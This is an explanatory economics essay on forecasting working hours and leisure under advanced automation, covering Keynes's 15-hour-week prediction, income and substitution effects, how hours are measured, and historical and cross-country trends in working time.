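# Leisure and working time under advanced automation: how to forecast them, and what a leisurely society would require

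## Keynes's forecast and the choice between work and free time

Working time is the time people spend on market work, which is work for pay or profit. When output per hour of work rises, a society can work the same hours and consume more, consume the same amount and work less, or do some of both. Economists have tried for about a century to forecast which it will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots make the forecast harder, because machines that could do most of what people do would change both what an hour of work pays and how much income reaches people who do not work.

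In the simplest version of the choice, free time means all waking time outside market work. It includes both leisure and home production, which is unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and childcare.

### What Keynes predicted

The best-known forecast came from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who published it as two magazine articles in October 1930. The world economy was in a slump, which Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, attributed to "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in what he called progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. Compound growth of about 2.1 per cent a year is enough for an eightfold rise over a century.

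Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them lifts one person above another. He conceded that relative needs might have no limit, but he thought absolute needs were limited, and that once people had met them they would prefer to devote their "further energies to non-economic purposes". If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he expected the struggle for subsistence to be over, or nearly over, within a century.

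The 15-hour week, which appears late in the essay, comes from Keynes's expectation that people would cope badly with idleness, not from his growth figures. He thought most of the rich of his day had failed disastrously at living without duties, and he wrote that "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". He proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, which "may put off the problem for a great while".

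Economists disagree about how literally to take this. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, doubts that Keynes meant 15 hours to be the general norm by 2030, since Keynes wrote of a gradual process that would go on "for many ages to come". The economic historian Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, considers the number a rough calculation but treats it as a prediction, converts it to 780 hours a year, and notes that Keynes was clearly thinking of men's work. Bibow's reading is closer to Keynes's wording, but 780 hours is the figure researchers usually test, and it is a useful benchmark.

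Incomes have grown as Keynes forecast, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. In the United States, income per head after tax rose from 7,231 dollars in 1930 to 52,095 in 2024, in 2017 prices, according to FRED's *Real Disposable Personal Income* (2025). That is 7.2 times as much, or 6.7 times if measured from 1929, before the Depression. Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries, but even there Crafts finds that output per person in 2011 was about five times its 1931 level. Over the same 80 years, British men's market work fell only from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, although their lifetime total of leisure and home production grew much faster than those figures suggest because retirements became longer. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), which uses OECD data, covers all workers, full-time and part-time. It gives 2024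 averages of 1,796 hours in the United States, 1,617 in Japan, 1,512 in the United Kingdom and 1,331 in Germany. The OECD compiles these numbers to follow each country over time, so small gaps between countries mean little, but differences in method cannot explain why even Germany's figure is so far above the 780 hours a year of a 15-hour week. Keynes was right that hours would fall. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that since 1800 the world has put 35 to 40 per cent of its productivity gains into shorter hours and the rest into more output.

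### One person's week

Take a worker who earns 20 an hour, in any currency, and works 40 hours a week. She has 800 a week to spend. If she sleeps eight hours a night, she has 112 waking hours a week, of which 72 are free. Leaving out taxes and saving, her budget is

spending = *w* × *h* + *T*

where *w* is her hourly wage, *h* is her hours of market work and *T* is unearned income: whatever she receives whether or not she works, such as dividends, rent, a pension or a cash transfer. To begin with, *T* is zero.

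Now her wage doubles to 40. She could keep working 40 hours and spend 1,600, or drop to 20 hours and still spend 800. The raise has made her richer, and it has also doubled the price of an hour off, from 20 to 40.

A thought experiment separates them. Suppose the raise came with a charge of 800 a week, which she owed whether she worked or not. At 40 hours she would earn 1,600, pay 800 and have 800 left, so she could keep her old week and would be no richer than before. At 35 hours she would have 600 left. Before the raise, 35 hours would have given her 700, and she chose 40 hours and 800 instead. The same reasoning rules out every other week shorter than 40 hours. Longer weeks now leave her with more than they used to, with 45 hours giving her 1,000 instead of 900. So if she changes her hours at all, she works more. Economists call this the substitution effect. A higher wage means people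 give up more money for each hour off, which pushes them to work more. The direction of the effect depends only on her tastes being consistent.

If the charge is then cancelled, an hour off still costs her 40, but she has 800 a week more than before. People with more money usually want more of most things they enjoy, including free time, so she works fewer hours. This tendency to work less when income rises is called the income effect.

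Suppose the substitution effect has raised her week to 45 hours. If her income effect is weak, she cuts two of those hours and works 43, earning 1,720. If it is strong, she cuts eleven and works 34, earning 1,360. Both choices are sensible and within her budget. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether a raise lengthens or shortens the working week. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and their sizes depend on people's preferences, which have to be measured.

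The economist Lionel Robbins explained this in 1930, the year of Keynes's essay. Falgueras‐Sorauren (2010), in *New Lights on the Robbinsian Theory of Work Supply*, credits him with the first use of income and substitution effects to explain how much people work. Robbins (1997), in *On the Elasticity of Demand for Income in Terms of Effort*, a reprint of the 1930 article, treats a worker as someone who exchanges effort for income. When her wage doubles, each unit of income takes half as much effort. She works more than before if she chooses more than twice her old income, and less if she chooses less than twice. In the example, twice the old income is 1,600 a week, so the woman earning 1,720 is working longer than before and the woman earning 1,360 is working less.

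Working time has both risen and fallen as wages grew. The free online textbook CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours* reports that the average British worker worked 266 days in 1600 and 318 in 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had begun to raise wages. During the twentieth century wages rose and hours fell. The textbook explains this by saying that poor workers wanted goods more than time, and that the income effect grew as they became better off. That is plausible, but nobody can observe preferences directly, and the textbook infers them from the same hours it sets out to explain.

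Keynes's forecast seems hard to meet in this budget. If her wage rises eightfold, to 160 an hour, a 15-hour week brings in 2,400, three times her starting income. But she could earn 6,400 by staying at 40 hours, and every hour she takes off costs her 160. She will choose 15 hours only if the income effect far outweighs the substitution effect throughout the rise in her wage. If Keynes meant instead that people would both work 15 hours and spend eight times as much, her wage would have to reach about 427, more than 21 times its starting level. He did not say which he meant.

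### The same person with unearned income

If her wage returns to 20 and she receives 800 a week of unearned income, she can spend 20 × *h* + 800. At 40 hours that is 1,600, the same as with the doubled wage. At any other number of hours, the two changes give her different amounts to spend.

| Hours of market work | Free waking hours | Spending at 20 an hour | Spending at 40 an hour | Spending at 20 an hour plus 800 unearned |
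|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 20 | 92 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 82 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 40 | 72 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 62 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

With the unearned income, an hour off still costs her 20 in lost wages, so there is an income effect but no substitution effect. She works fewer hours, or at most the same number, whereas after the raise she might have worked either more or fewer.

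The top row matters most for a society in which machines do much of the work. A person who stops working gets nothing from a raise, however large. If she wants to keep spending 800 a week, the doubled wage lets her cut her hours to 20, while the unearned income lets her cut them to zero. The unearned income also raises her reservation wage, the lowest wage at which she would choose to work, because she can now spend 800 a week without working.

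People most often go wrong in forecasting the effect of a fall in wages. If her wage falls from 20 to 10 and she gets nothing else, the two effects oppose each other again, because she gives up less pay for each hour off but is poorer and may well work longer to make up the loss. If she also gets the 800, both effects push her towards less work, because she still gives up less pay for each hour off and is now richer, with 1,200 at 40 hours. Knowing that automation lowers wages is therefore of little use for forecasting hours without also knowing who gets the unearned income.

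CORE Econ's *Income and substitution effects on hours of work and free time* applies the same contrast to a student with a 70-day summer break and a shop job at 90 dollars a day. With the preferences the textbook assumes, she takes 34 days off. She would take 39 if she were given 1,000 dollars, or 30 if her pay rose instead to 130 dollars a day. A second student, with different preferences, still takes 34 days off after receiving the gift and spends all of it. These numbers were chosen for teaching, and changing one constant in the assumed preferences is enough to reverse the response to a raise, so they don't show how strongly real people respond.

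### Who gets the gains, and the order of a forecast

So far we have taken the raise and the 800 as given. *Artificial intelligence and the 'age of leisure'* (2026), a post on Sex, Drugs and Economics, an economics lecturer's blog, applies the same budget to generative AI and calls it a strong assumption that productivity gains will reach wages at all. If they do not, people may still have more free time, but through weaker demand for their labour, cut hours or unemployment, which is not what Keynes had in mind. The gains would go to the machines' owners as unearned income, and other people would receive some of it only if they held shares or a government redistributed it.

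The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) counts employees' pay and benefits, plus the part of self-employed people's income that comes from their own work. An official US measure of the labour share of business output fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

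These points determine the order in which a forecaster has to work. She first chooses what to count, because hours per worker (the average for people who have a job) can hold steady while hours per adult (total market work divided by all adults, employed or not) falls. Then she establishes the trend. She separately estimates how people respond to higher wages and to unearned income, and considers the reasons people keep working that have little to do with money. Projecting what automation will do to wages and income from capital, and calculating how much unearned income people would need before they stopped working, is worthwhile only after these steps. Next she considers employers and laws, since a woman who would like to work 34 hours may find only 40-hour jobs. Workplaces that already use AI provide an early check on the projection. Last, she combines the results into scenarios and checks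 whether most people in each one have both free time and enough to live on.

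## Choosing which hours to forecast

Adults around the world average about 25 hours of market work a week, while those with a job average about 43. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, worked out both figures from labour force surveys in 160 countries. The averages differ because only 59 per cent of people aged 15 and over have a job.

A forecaster who says that hours will halve has to say whether she means hours per worker or hours per adult. If a third of the world's workers lost their jobs and the others kept their old hours, hours per worker would stay at 43 a week and hours per adult would drop to 17. Hours per adult can also stay the same while people's working weeks change a great deal. According to Gethin and Saez, Americans aged 20 to 59 averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and still do, because men's weeks got shorter while more women took paid jobs.

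### The week and the year

A single survey can give several figures for the working week, depending on which people and days are counted. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.0 hours a day in 2025, weekends included, or 21 hours a week. People with jobs averaged 5.0 hours a day over all seven days, or 35 a week. Full-time workers averaged 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked, or 42.5 over five such days.

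Annual hours depend on holidays as well as on the length of the working week. The main US household survey covers the week that includes the 12th of the month, which officials chose to avoid most holidays. Multiplying that week's hours by 52 therefore overstates the annual total, as IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* explains. The error matters most when comparing countries. Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs‐Schündeln (2019), in *Hours Worked in Europe and the United States*, found that Europeans work 14 per cent fewer hours per person than Americans, and that differences in weeks worked account for between a quarter and a half of the gap. Avenir Suisse calculates that full-time workers in Switzerland averaged about 47 hours a week in 1930 and average about 40 now, but the current figure falls to 35 after subtracting paid leave and public holidays.

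Statisticians also disagree about whether to average hours over workers or jobs. A woman with two 20-hour jobs counts as one 40-hour worker in the US household survey and as two 20-hour jobs in the survey of employers, which also records hours paid instead of hours worked. The household series has stayed around 39 hours a week with no long-run trend, while the employers' series fell until the early 1990s. IZA World of Labor reports that researchers can explain the difference in level but only part of the difference in trend. Our World in Data's *How are working hours measured* (2021) found estimates for France in 2000 ranging from 1,443 to 1,642 hours a year. The gap is nearly five 40-hour weeks, though it is small compared with the fall in hours since 1870. A forecaster who takes her starting point from one series and her trend from another can easily produce a change that never happened.

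### Separating leisure from unpaid work

Researchers use time-use diaries to separate leisure from home production. In the American survey, an interviewer telephones one person per household and asks her to go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., saying what she did and for how long. If she did two things at once, the interviewer records the main one. About 6,100 people took part in 2025.

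Coders then sort the activities by rule. Making breakfast for a son is household work, keeping an eye on him while he swims is childcare, and watching television with him is leisure. Looking for a job counts as work. Leisure and sports came to 5.2 hours a day in 2025. But if leisure means all waking time outside market work, home production and schooling, it also includes meals, washing and dressing, and comes to about 7.9 hours in the same diaries.

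Diaries make it harder to exaggerate working hours, because people have to remember only one day and their activities have to add up to 24 hours. In *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, Frazis and Stewart (2014) compared diaries with the same people's answers to direct questions about their hours. When asked for their usual hours during the time-use interview, people overstated them by 3.7 a week. When asked in the household survey how many hours they had actually worked in the previous week, they understated them by 0.9, when the comparison used diaries from the same weeks of the month. A 2011 article had claimed that people overestimate on every such question, but Frazis and Stewart found that its main table could not be right, since in one place the figures implied that men made up a negative share of the sample.

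The diaries' weaknesses mostly affect leisure. Adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else, and 1.9 of those hours count as leisure. Each person reports only one day, which is enough to estimate averages for a large group but not to identify which individuals are short of free time all year. The 2025 diaries also have a gap from 30 September to 11 November because of the federal government shutdown. Abraham and colleagues found little support in 2006 for the idea that people fail to respond because they are busy, according to the *Summary of ATUS Nonresponse Bias Studies*.

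The choice of definition distorts estimates of leisure more than any of these errors. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that American men gained 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women 4 to 8. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, objected that they had sorted activities inconsistently over time and had counted as leisure some things that people do not much enjoy. Her corrected estimates were 1 to 4 hours for men and 3 to 5 for women. Ramey and Francis (2006), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, found that leisure per head was about the same as in 1900, but in the version they published in 2009 it rose by four or five hours a week. A forecast of two extra hours of leisure a week is well within the range of these disagreements.

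### A lifetime of hours

Leisure is also spread unevenly over a life. Americans aged 35 to 44 had 3.9 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025, and those aged 75 and over had 7.4. A society could therefore gain a lot of free time without changing the working week if people lived longer after they stopped working.

Crafts measured this for British men aged 20, using

lifetime market work = (*e* − *R*) × *H*

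lifetime hours outside market work = 5,844 × *e* − (*e* − *R*) × *H*

where *e* is the number of further years a 20-year-old can expect to live, *R* is the number of those years he can expect to spend retired, and *H* is annual hours of market work. The 5,844 is the number of waking hours in a year, with eight hours a night for sleep. To estimate *R*, Crafts took each age from 50 to 89, worked out the chance that a 20-year-old would live to that age, still be in the labour force and then retire, and multiplied it by the years he would have left. Adding up the results gives the expected length of retirement.

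In 1931 a 20-year-old could expect to live 47.1 more years, 4.66 of them in retirement, and men worked 2,500 hours a year. That came to 106,100 hours of market work and 169,152 other waking hours. In 2011 a 20-year-old could expect to live 59.4 more years, 16.37 of them in retirement, and men worked 1,840 hours a year, which came to 79,175 hours of market work and 267,959 other waking hours. Waking time outside market work rose by 58.4 per cent.

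Men worked for about as many years in 2011 as in 1931, 43.0 against 42.4. Of the 98,807 hours gained, about 72,000 are the waking hours in 12.3 extra years of life, and only about 27,000 come from doing less market work. The 58 per cent gain is therefore due more to falling death rates than to any decision to take productivity gains as free time. Retirement accounts for 69.3 per cent of the gain. Before retirement men gained only 21.4 per cent, and more than half of that came from holidays, which grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

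Splitting the total into leisure and home production takes more guesswork, since Britain has no suitable diaries for 1931. Crafts assumed that working-age men did about 249 hours of home production a year in 1931, half as much as in the early 1970s. He based this partly on the United States, where men's weekly home production roughly doubled between 1930 and 1970 as more women took jobs. On that assumption, lifetime leisure rose by 42.4 per cent. The rise would be 37.2 per cent if men in 1931 did a quarter as much home production as in the early 1970s, and 47.9 per cent if they did three quarters as much.

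| Lifetime hours, British man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast, as Crafts reconstructs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Home production and leisure together | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |

Keynes never made a lifetime forecast, so Crafts reconstructed one. He assumed a working year of 780 hours, retirement for everyone at 65, and no increase in men's home production, because few people in 1930 expected married women to take jobs in large numbers. He used death rates from 1961, which are close to the lowest that demographers in the 1930s thought possible. The reconstructed forecast is a 53.0 per cent rise in time outside market work, less than men's actual rise of 58.4 per cent. For leisure alone, it is a rise of 56.5 per cent, compared with an actual rise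 of 42.4 per cent.

The reconstruction contains a small error: 35,233 hours at 780 hours a year is 45.2 years of work, but men who start at 20 and stop at 65 can work at most 45. Assuming 40 years instead raises the forecast to about 55 per cent, so Crafts's comparison still holds. But it depends on the longevity assumption, because British men beat Keynes's forecast only if he is assumed to have expected them to die much younger than they did. With the life expectancy of 2011 and the 43 years men actually worked, a 780-hour year would have raised time outside market work by about 85 per cent.

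Crafts also assumed that men in each year judged their prospects by the death and retirement rates of the time. If we instead use the rates that each generation went on to face, with projections for the youngest, expected retirement lengthened by about 8 years rather than 11.7. Expected leisure also varied widely around the average. In 2011 men with degrees could expect about 243,000 hours and men with no qualifications about 202,000, mainly because graduates live longer.

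Schooling shortens working life by delaying its start, but Crafts's method leaves this out because it counts every year from 20 to retirement as a working year. Avenir Suisse includes schooling, and estimates that a Swiss man at university today will average about 20 hours of work a week over his life, against more than 40 for his counterpart in 1930. This probably overstates the fall for the average man, because the university student starts full-time work only after 25. Studying is not leisure, so a forecaster who includes those years should report them separately.

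### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

In a blog post about AI, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that a 40 per cent unemployment rate and a three-day week are "to a first approximation" the same thing (*AI, Unemployment and Work*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). If 100 adults each work 40 hours a week and 40 of them lose their jobs, the other 60 work a total of 2,400 hours. If all 100 go down to three eight-hour days instead, they work the same total. Hours per adult fall to 24 in both cases, but hours per worker fall only in the second.

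Tabarrok concludes that the difference between catastrophe and wonderland "boils down to distribution", and that governments have more control over how work is shared than over what AI does to the total. As evidence that less work need not mean unemployment, he points out that Americans worked about 30 per cent of their lives in 1870 and work about 10 per cent today. That 10 per cent is consistent with Crafts, who reports that British men in 2011 worked 22.8 per cent of their waking hours after the age of 20. Over a whole life, with childhood and sleep included, his figure is about 11 per cent.

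The arithmetic is right, and the argument is useful against people who treat any fall in hours as a disaster. But it leaves out most of what people care about, beginning with income. At 20 an hour, total pay is 48,000 a week either way. With unemployment, 60 people earn 800 each and 40 earn nothing. With a three-day week, everyone earns 480, a 40 per cent pay cut. The hourly wage would have to rise by two thirds for everyone to keep earning 800.

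It also leaves out whether people chose their hours. Someone who asks for a three-day week values the two extra days off at more than the 320 in pay she gives up. Someone who wants a job at the going wage and cannot find one loses 800 in pay and gains 40 hours that she values at less than that. If an employer imposed the three-day week on people who wanted five days, they would be worse off too, though each would lose less than someone with no job.

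It also leaves out who bears the loss. Losing all your pay is usually much worse than losing 40 per cent of it, so the same total loss does more harm when it falls on fewer people. It also matters whether the same 40 people stay out of work for decades or everyone takes a turn out of work with an income during that time, which would look more like a sabbatical. Crafts's formula would not capture this at all, because it multiplies the years men spend in the labour force by the hours of those who have jobs. A man who spent five years looking for work would count as having worked throughout.

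Even the equal totals are only approximate. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, the economist Dean Baker argues for shorter hours because, he says, 20 per cent fewer hours per worker means 20 per cent more jobs, though he calls this a "crude approximation". If total hours stayed fixed, the increase would be 25 per cent, but the total may change. If machines replace translators, cutting nurses' hours will not give the translators work unless they can retrain. Tabarrok accepts that AI might make some people unemployable, though he thinks this claim is harder to defend than the claim that AI will make many people more productive.

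The same questions apply to retirement. Time off at 70 on a good pension is different from being too old to hire, and some of the retirement that Crafts counts was compulsory. In a 1994 British survey, 53 per cent of men had an upper limit on their retirement age. But pensions paid for much of this retirement. The number of people drawing an occupational pension in Britain rose from 0.2 million in 1936 to 9.2 million in 2011. Across countries, Gethin and Saez find that national income no longer predicts how much old people work once they account for pension coverage.

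A forecaster should therefore state the measure, the population, and whether the time off is chosen and paid for. "Hours will fall by 40 per cent by 2050" could describe either of Tabarrok's futures. A more useful forecast would be "By 2050, market work per adult aged 20 to 59, holidays included, will fall from 30 hours a week to 18, mostly because people with jobs choose shorter weeks on the same annual pay", which describes only one of them and which a reader could check. If the fall came instead from people who wanted jobs and had nothing else to live on, the forecaster should count those hours separately, as lack of work.

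## Establishing the historical trend

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, estimated that hours of market work per head of population fell by 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. They fitted one common trend to 25 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, and allowed each country its own level of hours. At that rate, hours take 150 years to halve. The decline is easy to miss in ten or twenty years of figures because recessions and recoveries change hours by more.

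They then tried other countries, periods and measures. The last column of the table shows how hours would change if each rate continued for 50 years.

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Change over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per head, 25 countries | 1870–1998 | −0.46% | −21% |
| Hours per head, same countries | 1950–1998 | −0.40% | −18% |
| Hours per person aged 15 to 64, nine countries | 1950–2015 | −0.46% | −20% |
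| Hours per person aged 15 to 64, all countries with data | post-war | −0.34% | −16% |
| US hours per person aged 14 and over | 1900–2005 | −0.29% | −13% |
| US hours per person aged 15 to 64 | 1950–2013 | no significant trend | 0 |
| US weekly hours per worker, outside farming | 1830–2015 | −0.32% | −15% |
| US weekly hours per worker, outside farming | 1970–2015 | −0.21% | −10% |

### The American exception

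Most macroeconomic models assume that hours stay constant in the long run, and the main justification is that hours per adult are flat in American data beginning in 1950. Boppart and Krusell consider the United States an outlier, along with Canada. Even in the United States, the average worker's week kept getting shorter after the war, and hours per adult held steady only because more women took jobs. This shift can happen only once, so Boppart and Krusell expect American hours to fall if participation stops rising and productivity keeps growing.

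They suggest three other reasons for the flat line, without testing which mattered most. Reagan's tax cuts in the 1980s made work pay better. The baby boomers reached the ages at which people work most. And median wages have grown little since the late 1970s, so the typical worker had little extra income to spend on time off.

Gethin and Saez find that, among adults aged 20 to 59, hours have been as stable in western Europe, Latin America and much of Asia and Africa as in the United States, so they do not see the United States as an exception. They attribute the lower hours of young and old people to schools and pensions. Boppart and Krusell reply in effect that schooling is too small a factor. Time spent at school and on homework rose by less than two hours a week per American between 1900 and 2005, while market work per adult fell by 4.7 hours over the twentieth century. Longer retirements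 probably explain much of the rest. The disagreement matters for forecasting because, on Gethin and Saez's account, the trend for people in mid-life is zero, whatever happens to the average.

### How far to trust the early figures

Boppart and Krusell's long series comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison and has figures for only six years between 1870 and 1998. The earliest figures are direct measurements only for Britain. Those for other countries are extrapolations, which lie on a smooth path by construction and so may make the decline look steadier than it was. The estimate for 1950 to 1998 avoids this problem, and at 0.40 per cent a year it isn't much lower than the estimate for the whole period.

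Data on working hours in poorer countries are weak even for recent decades. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) checked the Total Economy Database, which many economists use. It has 304 annual figures for countries with incomes that would put them in the poorest third of the world today. Of these, 89 are interpolations or extrapolations. Another 196 come from the Asian Productivity Organization, and only 42 of those, from four countries, trace back to a source with any information on hours per worker. Some of the remaining figures come from historians who estimated annual hours from the number of public holidays and vacation days set by law.

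The longest global series has the same problem. In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate that annual hours per worker worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025, and hours per person aged 15 to 64 from 2,100 to 1,300. Hours per person fell by an average of only 0.2 per cent a year, less than half of Boppart and Krusell's rate. Most of that fall came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and working-time laws were spreading, so a trend measured from 1870 includes most of the steep decline and little of the slower period before it.

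### Poor countries and rich countries

Comparing countries today is a second way to see how growth affects hours. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos collected household surveys from 80 countries and relied mainly on the 48 where interviewers worked all year and asked about actual hours in every job. Adults in the poorest third of countries averaged 28.5 hours of market work a week, compared with 18.9 in the richest third. Where output per hour was 1 per cent higher, hours per adult were 0.15 per cent lower.

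Andreescu and colleagues get the same figure, 0.15, from two centuries of history. The agreement is encouraging, but the figure means that working hours respond only weakly to productivity. If this relationship holds, productivity has to rise about a hundredfold for hours to halve.

The average also combines two different patterns, which *Structural Change in Labor Supply and Cross-Country Differences in Hours Worked* (Bick, Lagakos and colleagues, 2022) separates. The share of adults with a job is 22 percentage points lower in middle-income countries than in poor ones, while hours per worker are slightly higher. In rich countries, employment is 2 points higher than in middle-income countries, and workers put in 5.5 fewer hours a week.

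Farms and family businesses account for much of the difference. In poor countries 64 per cent of workers are self-employed people or unpaid family members with little education, compared with 19 per cent in middle-income countries and 6 per cent in rich ones. This kind of work is easy to take up, but it often fills only part of the week or year. As countries develop, people leave it for wage jobs with longer hours, or stop doing market work altogether. This shift is estimated to explain more than half of the fall in hours at the lower levels of income. Rich countries have already made the shift, so the overall gap between poor and rich countries is of little use for forecasting their future hours.

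Researchers disagree about working hours in poor countries. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a summary of Gethin and Saez's research on 160 countries, gives 23 hours a week per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The two studies cover different countries and group them differently, which may explain some of the five-hour gap between their estimates for the poorest countries. Their estimates for rich countries are nearly the same.

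Bick, Lagakos and colleagues also used their model to forecast working hours. As countries get richer, the fixed costs of having a job, such as a long commute or dangerous conditions, tend to fall. This draws more people into work, which offsets the tendency of people with higher incomes to want more time off. If both trends continue, average hours stay roughly constant for the next 60 years, then have to fall again because fixed costs cannot go below zero. This is only one possible path, and the 60-year figure deserves little weight, because the model's fixed costs are estimates chosen to match employment rates. But the model does show how a long decline in hours can stall even if people want leisure as much as before.

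### Hours since 2000

The decline stalled in many rich countries and reversed in some. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, compared hours per person aged 15 to 64 in the United States and 20 other rich countries. With the American figure set at 100 in each decade, the others averaged 99 in the 1970s, 85 in the 1990s and 92 in the 2010s. About half of the gap that opened between the 1970s and the 1990s had closed by the 2010s.

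| Hours per person (United States = 100) | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 95 | 72 | 77 |
| Germany | 127 | 76 | 83 |
| Japan | 118 | 106 | 114 |
| Spain | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 91 | 99 |
| Average of 20 countries | 99 | 85 | 92 |

This is partly because hours per person in the United States declined after the early 2000s, having risen since 1970. But hours also rose in every other G7 country, modestly in Canada, France and Germany and by more in Italy, Japan and Britain. This rise came entirely from higher employment. Relative to the United States, the other countries' employment rates rose by about 11 per cent between the 1990s and the 2010s, while their hours per worker fell by about 2 per cent.

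Bick, Blandin and Fuchs-Schündeln (2022), in *Reassessing Economic Constraints*, seem to contradict this. In labour force surveys for the United States and 18 European countries, they found that hours per person fell in 14 of the 19 between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, by 4.7 per cent on average. Hours per worker fell in all 19. But they count everyone aged 15 and over, and Europe has been ageing. In the 17 countries where they could make the comparison, the employment rate rose by 4.4 percentage points among people aged 15 to 74, but by only 2.5 points once they included people over 74. Birinci and colleagues divide by the population aged 15 to 64, so a growing number of pensioners doesn't lower their average. The gap with the United States still narrowed when they tried other age ranges.

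Both teams find more people in work outside the United States and no sign of longer working weeks. Whether hours per adult rose or fell depends on who counts as an adult.

### Prescott's tax explanation

In 2004 the economist Edward Prescott argued in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?* that the gap in working hours opened because taxes had risen in Europe relative to the United States.

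Suppose the worker who earns 20 an hour for 40 hours a week pays 40 per cent of her earnings in taxes on her pay and her shopping, or 320 a week. If the government spends the 320 on things she would otherwise have bought, such as health care, she is about as well off as before, so there is little income effect. But an hour off now costs her 12 instead of 20, and on this argument the substitution effect leads her to work less.

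Taxes are a poor candidate for explaining the long decline in working hours. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, point out that output per hour in the richest third of countries is more than 16 times that in the poorest third, while taxes as a share of national income are only about twice as high. In their model, the income effect accounts for about 71 per cent of the link between income and hours. Taxes are a good candidate for explaining differences in hours among rich countries, and the paper allows that taxes and benefits may be the main reason for them.

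Gethin and Saez doubt even that. In their 2025 paper, *Global Working Hours*, they find that higher taxes on work go with shorter hours, both across countries and within them over time. Controlling for government transfers only partly weakens this link, but controlling for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs removes it. High-tax countries tend to have strict rules as well, so it is hard to be sure whether the taxes or the rules shorten hours, but the result is a serious problem for forecasting hours from tax rates alone.

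Taxes don't seem to explain why the gap in hours has narrowed since 2000 either. Birinci and colleagues studied eight countries in detail and find that tax changes had a significant effect on hours only in Sweden. Prescott may still have been right that taxes opened the gap.

### Health benefits and the American fall

Birinci and colleagues attribute the American decline mainly to public health insurance for people without jobs. The largest programme, Medicaid, is meant for people on low incomes, and it covered roughly 20 million Americans in the early 1970s and almost 100 million in the early 2020s. People who take a job may earn too much to keep their coverage, so the programme's growth made not working more attractive, especially for people with low wages.

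To measure this, they built a model in which each person decides whether to have a job and, if so, for how many hours. People differ in their wage, their income from wealth, the benefits they would get without a job, how much they dislike each extra hour, and the fixed cost of working at all. Some of this is in the survey data. For people without jobs, they estimated a likely wage from similar people who work, and for workers they estimated benefits from similar people who don't. They inferred each person's dislike of work by finding the value that would make her actual hours her best choice. They then changed one factor at a time and recalculated everyone's hours. To test wages, for example, they gave each person the wage that someone of the same rank in her age, education and family group had in an average year of the period.

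The model's results depend on how strongly people respond to pay. Birinci and colleagues estimated this by comparing hours with after-tax pay across countries and years. When after-tax pay is 1 per cent higher, people with jobs work 0.06 per cent more hours, and the employment rate is 0.32 per cent higher. These figures are Marshallian elasticities, which include both the income and the substitution effect. The hours estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the employment estimate is only weakly significant. They set up their model to reproduce both, so its results are no more certain than these estimates. Both estimates imply that higher pay leads to more work, whereas in the long historical record hours fell as pay rose. A forecaster has to resolve that conflict before projecting anything from wages.

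The table shows how much each factor changed American hours per person aged 15 to 64. The totals leave out the effect of changes in the population's age, education and family structure.

| Approximate change in hours, per cent | Around 1980 to the 1990s | Around 2000 to the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Income from wealth and other non-work sources | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Dislike of extra hours | +8.2 | −1.8 |
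| Fixed costs of having a job | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Taxes | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Health benefits | −3.7 | −6.3 |
| Total change | +4.8 | −6.9 |

The rows don't add up to the totals because each shows the effect of changing one factor alone, and the table leaves out other kinds of benefit. Still, health benefits are the only large negative entry after 2000. Differences between groups also support the explanation. Hours fell by about 14 per cent among Americans who had not finished high school, and in the model health benefits account for nearly all of that fall. Among people with education beyond high school, hours fell by 6 per cent, and benefits account for only about a third of it. Across 24 groups by age, education and family status, changes in health benefits account for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in hours.

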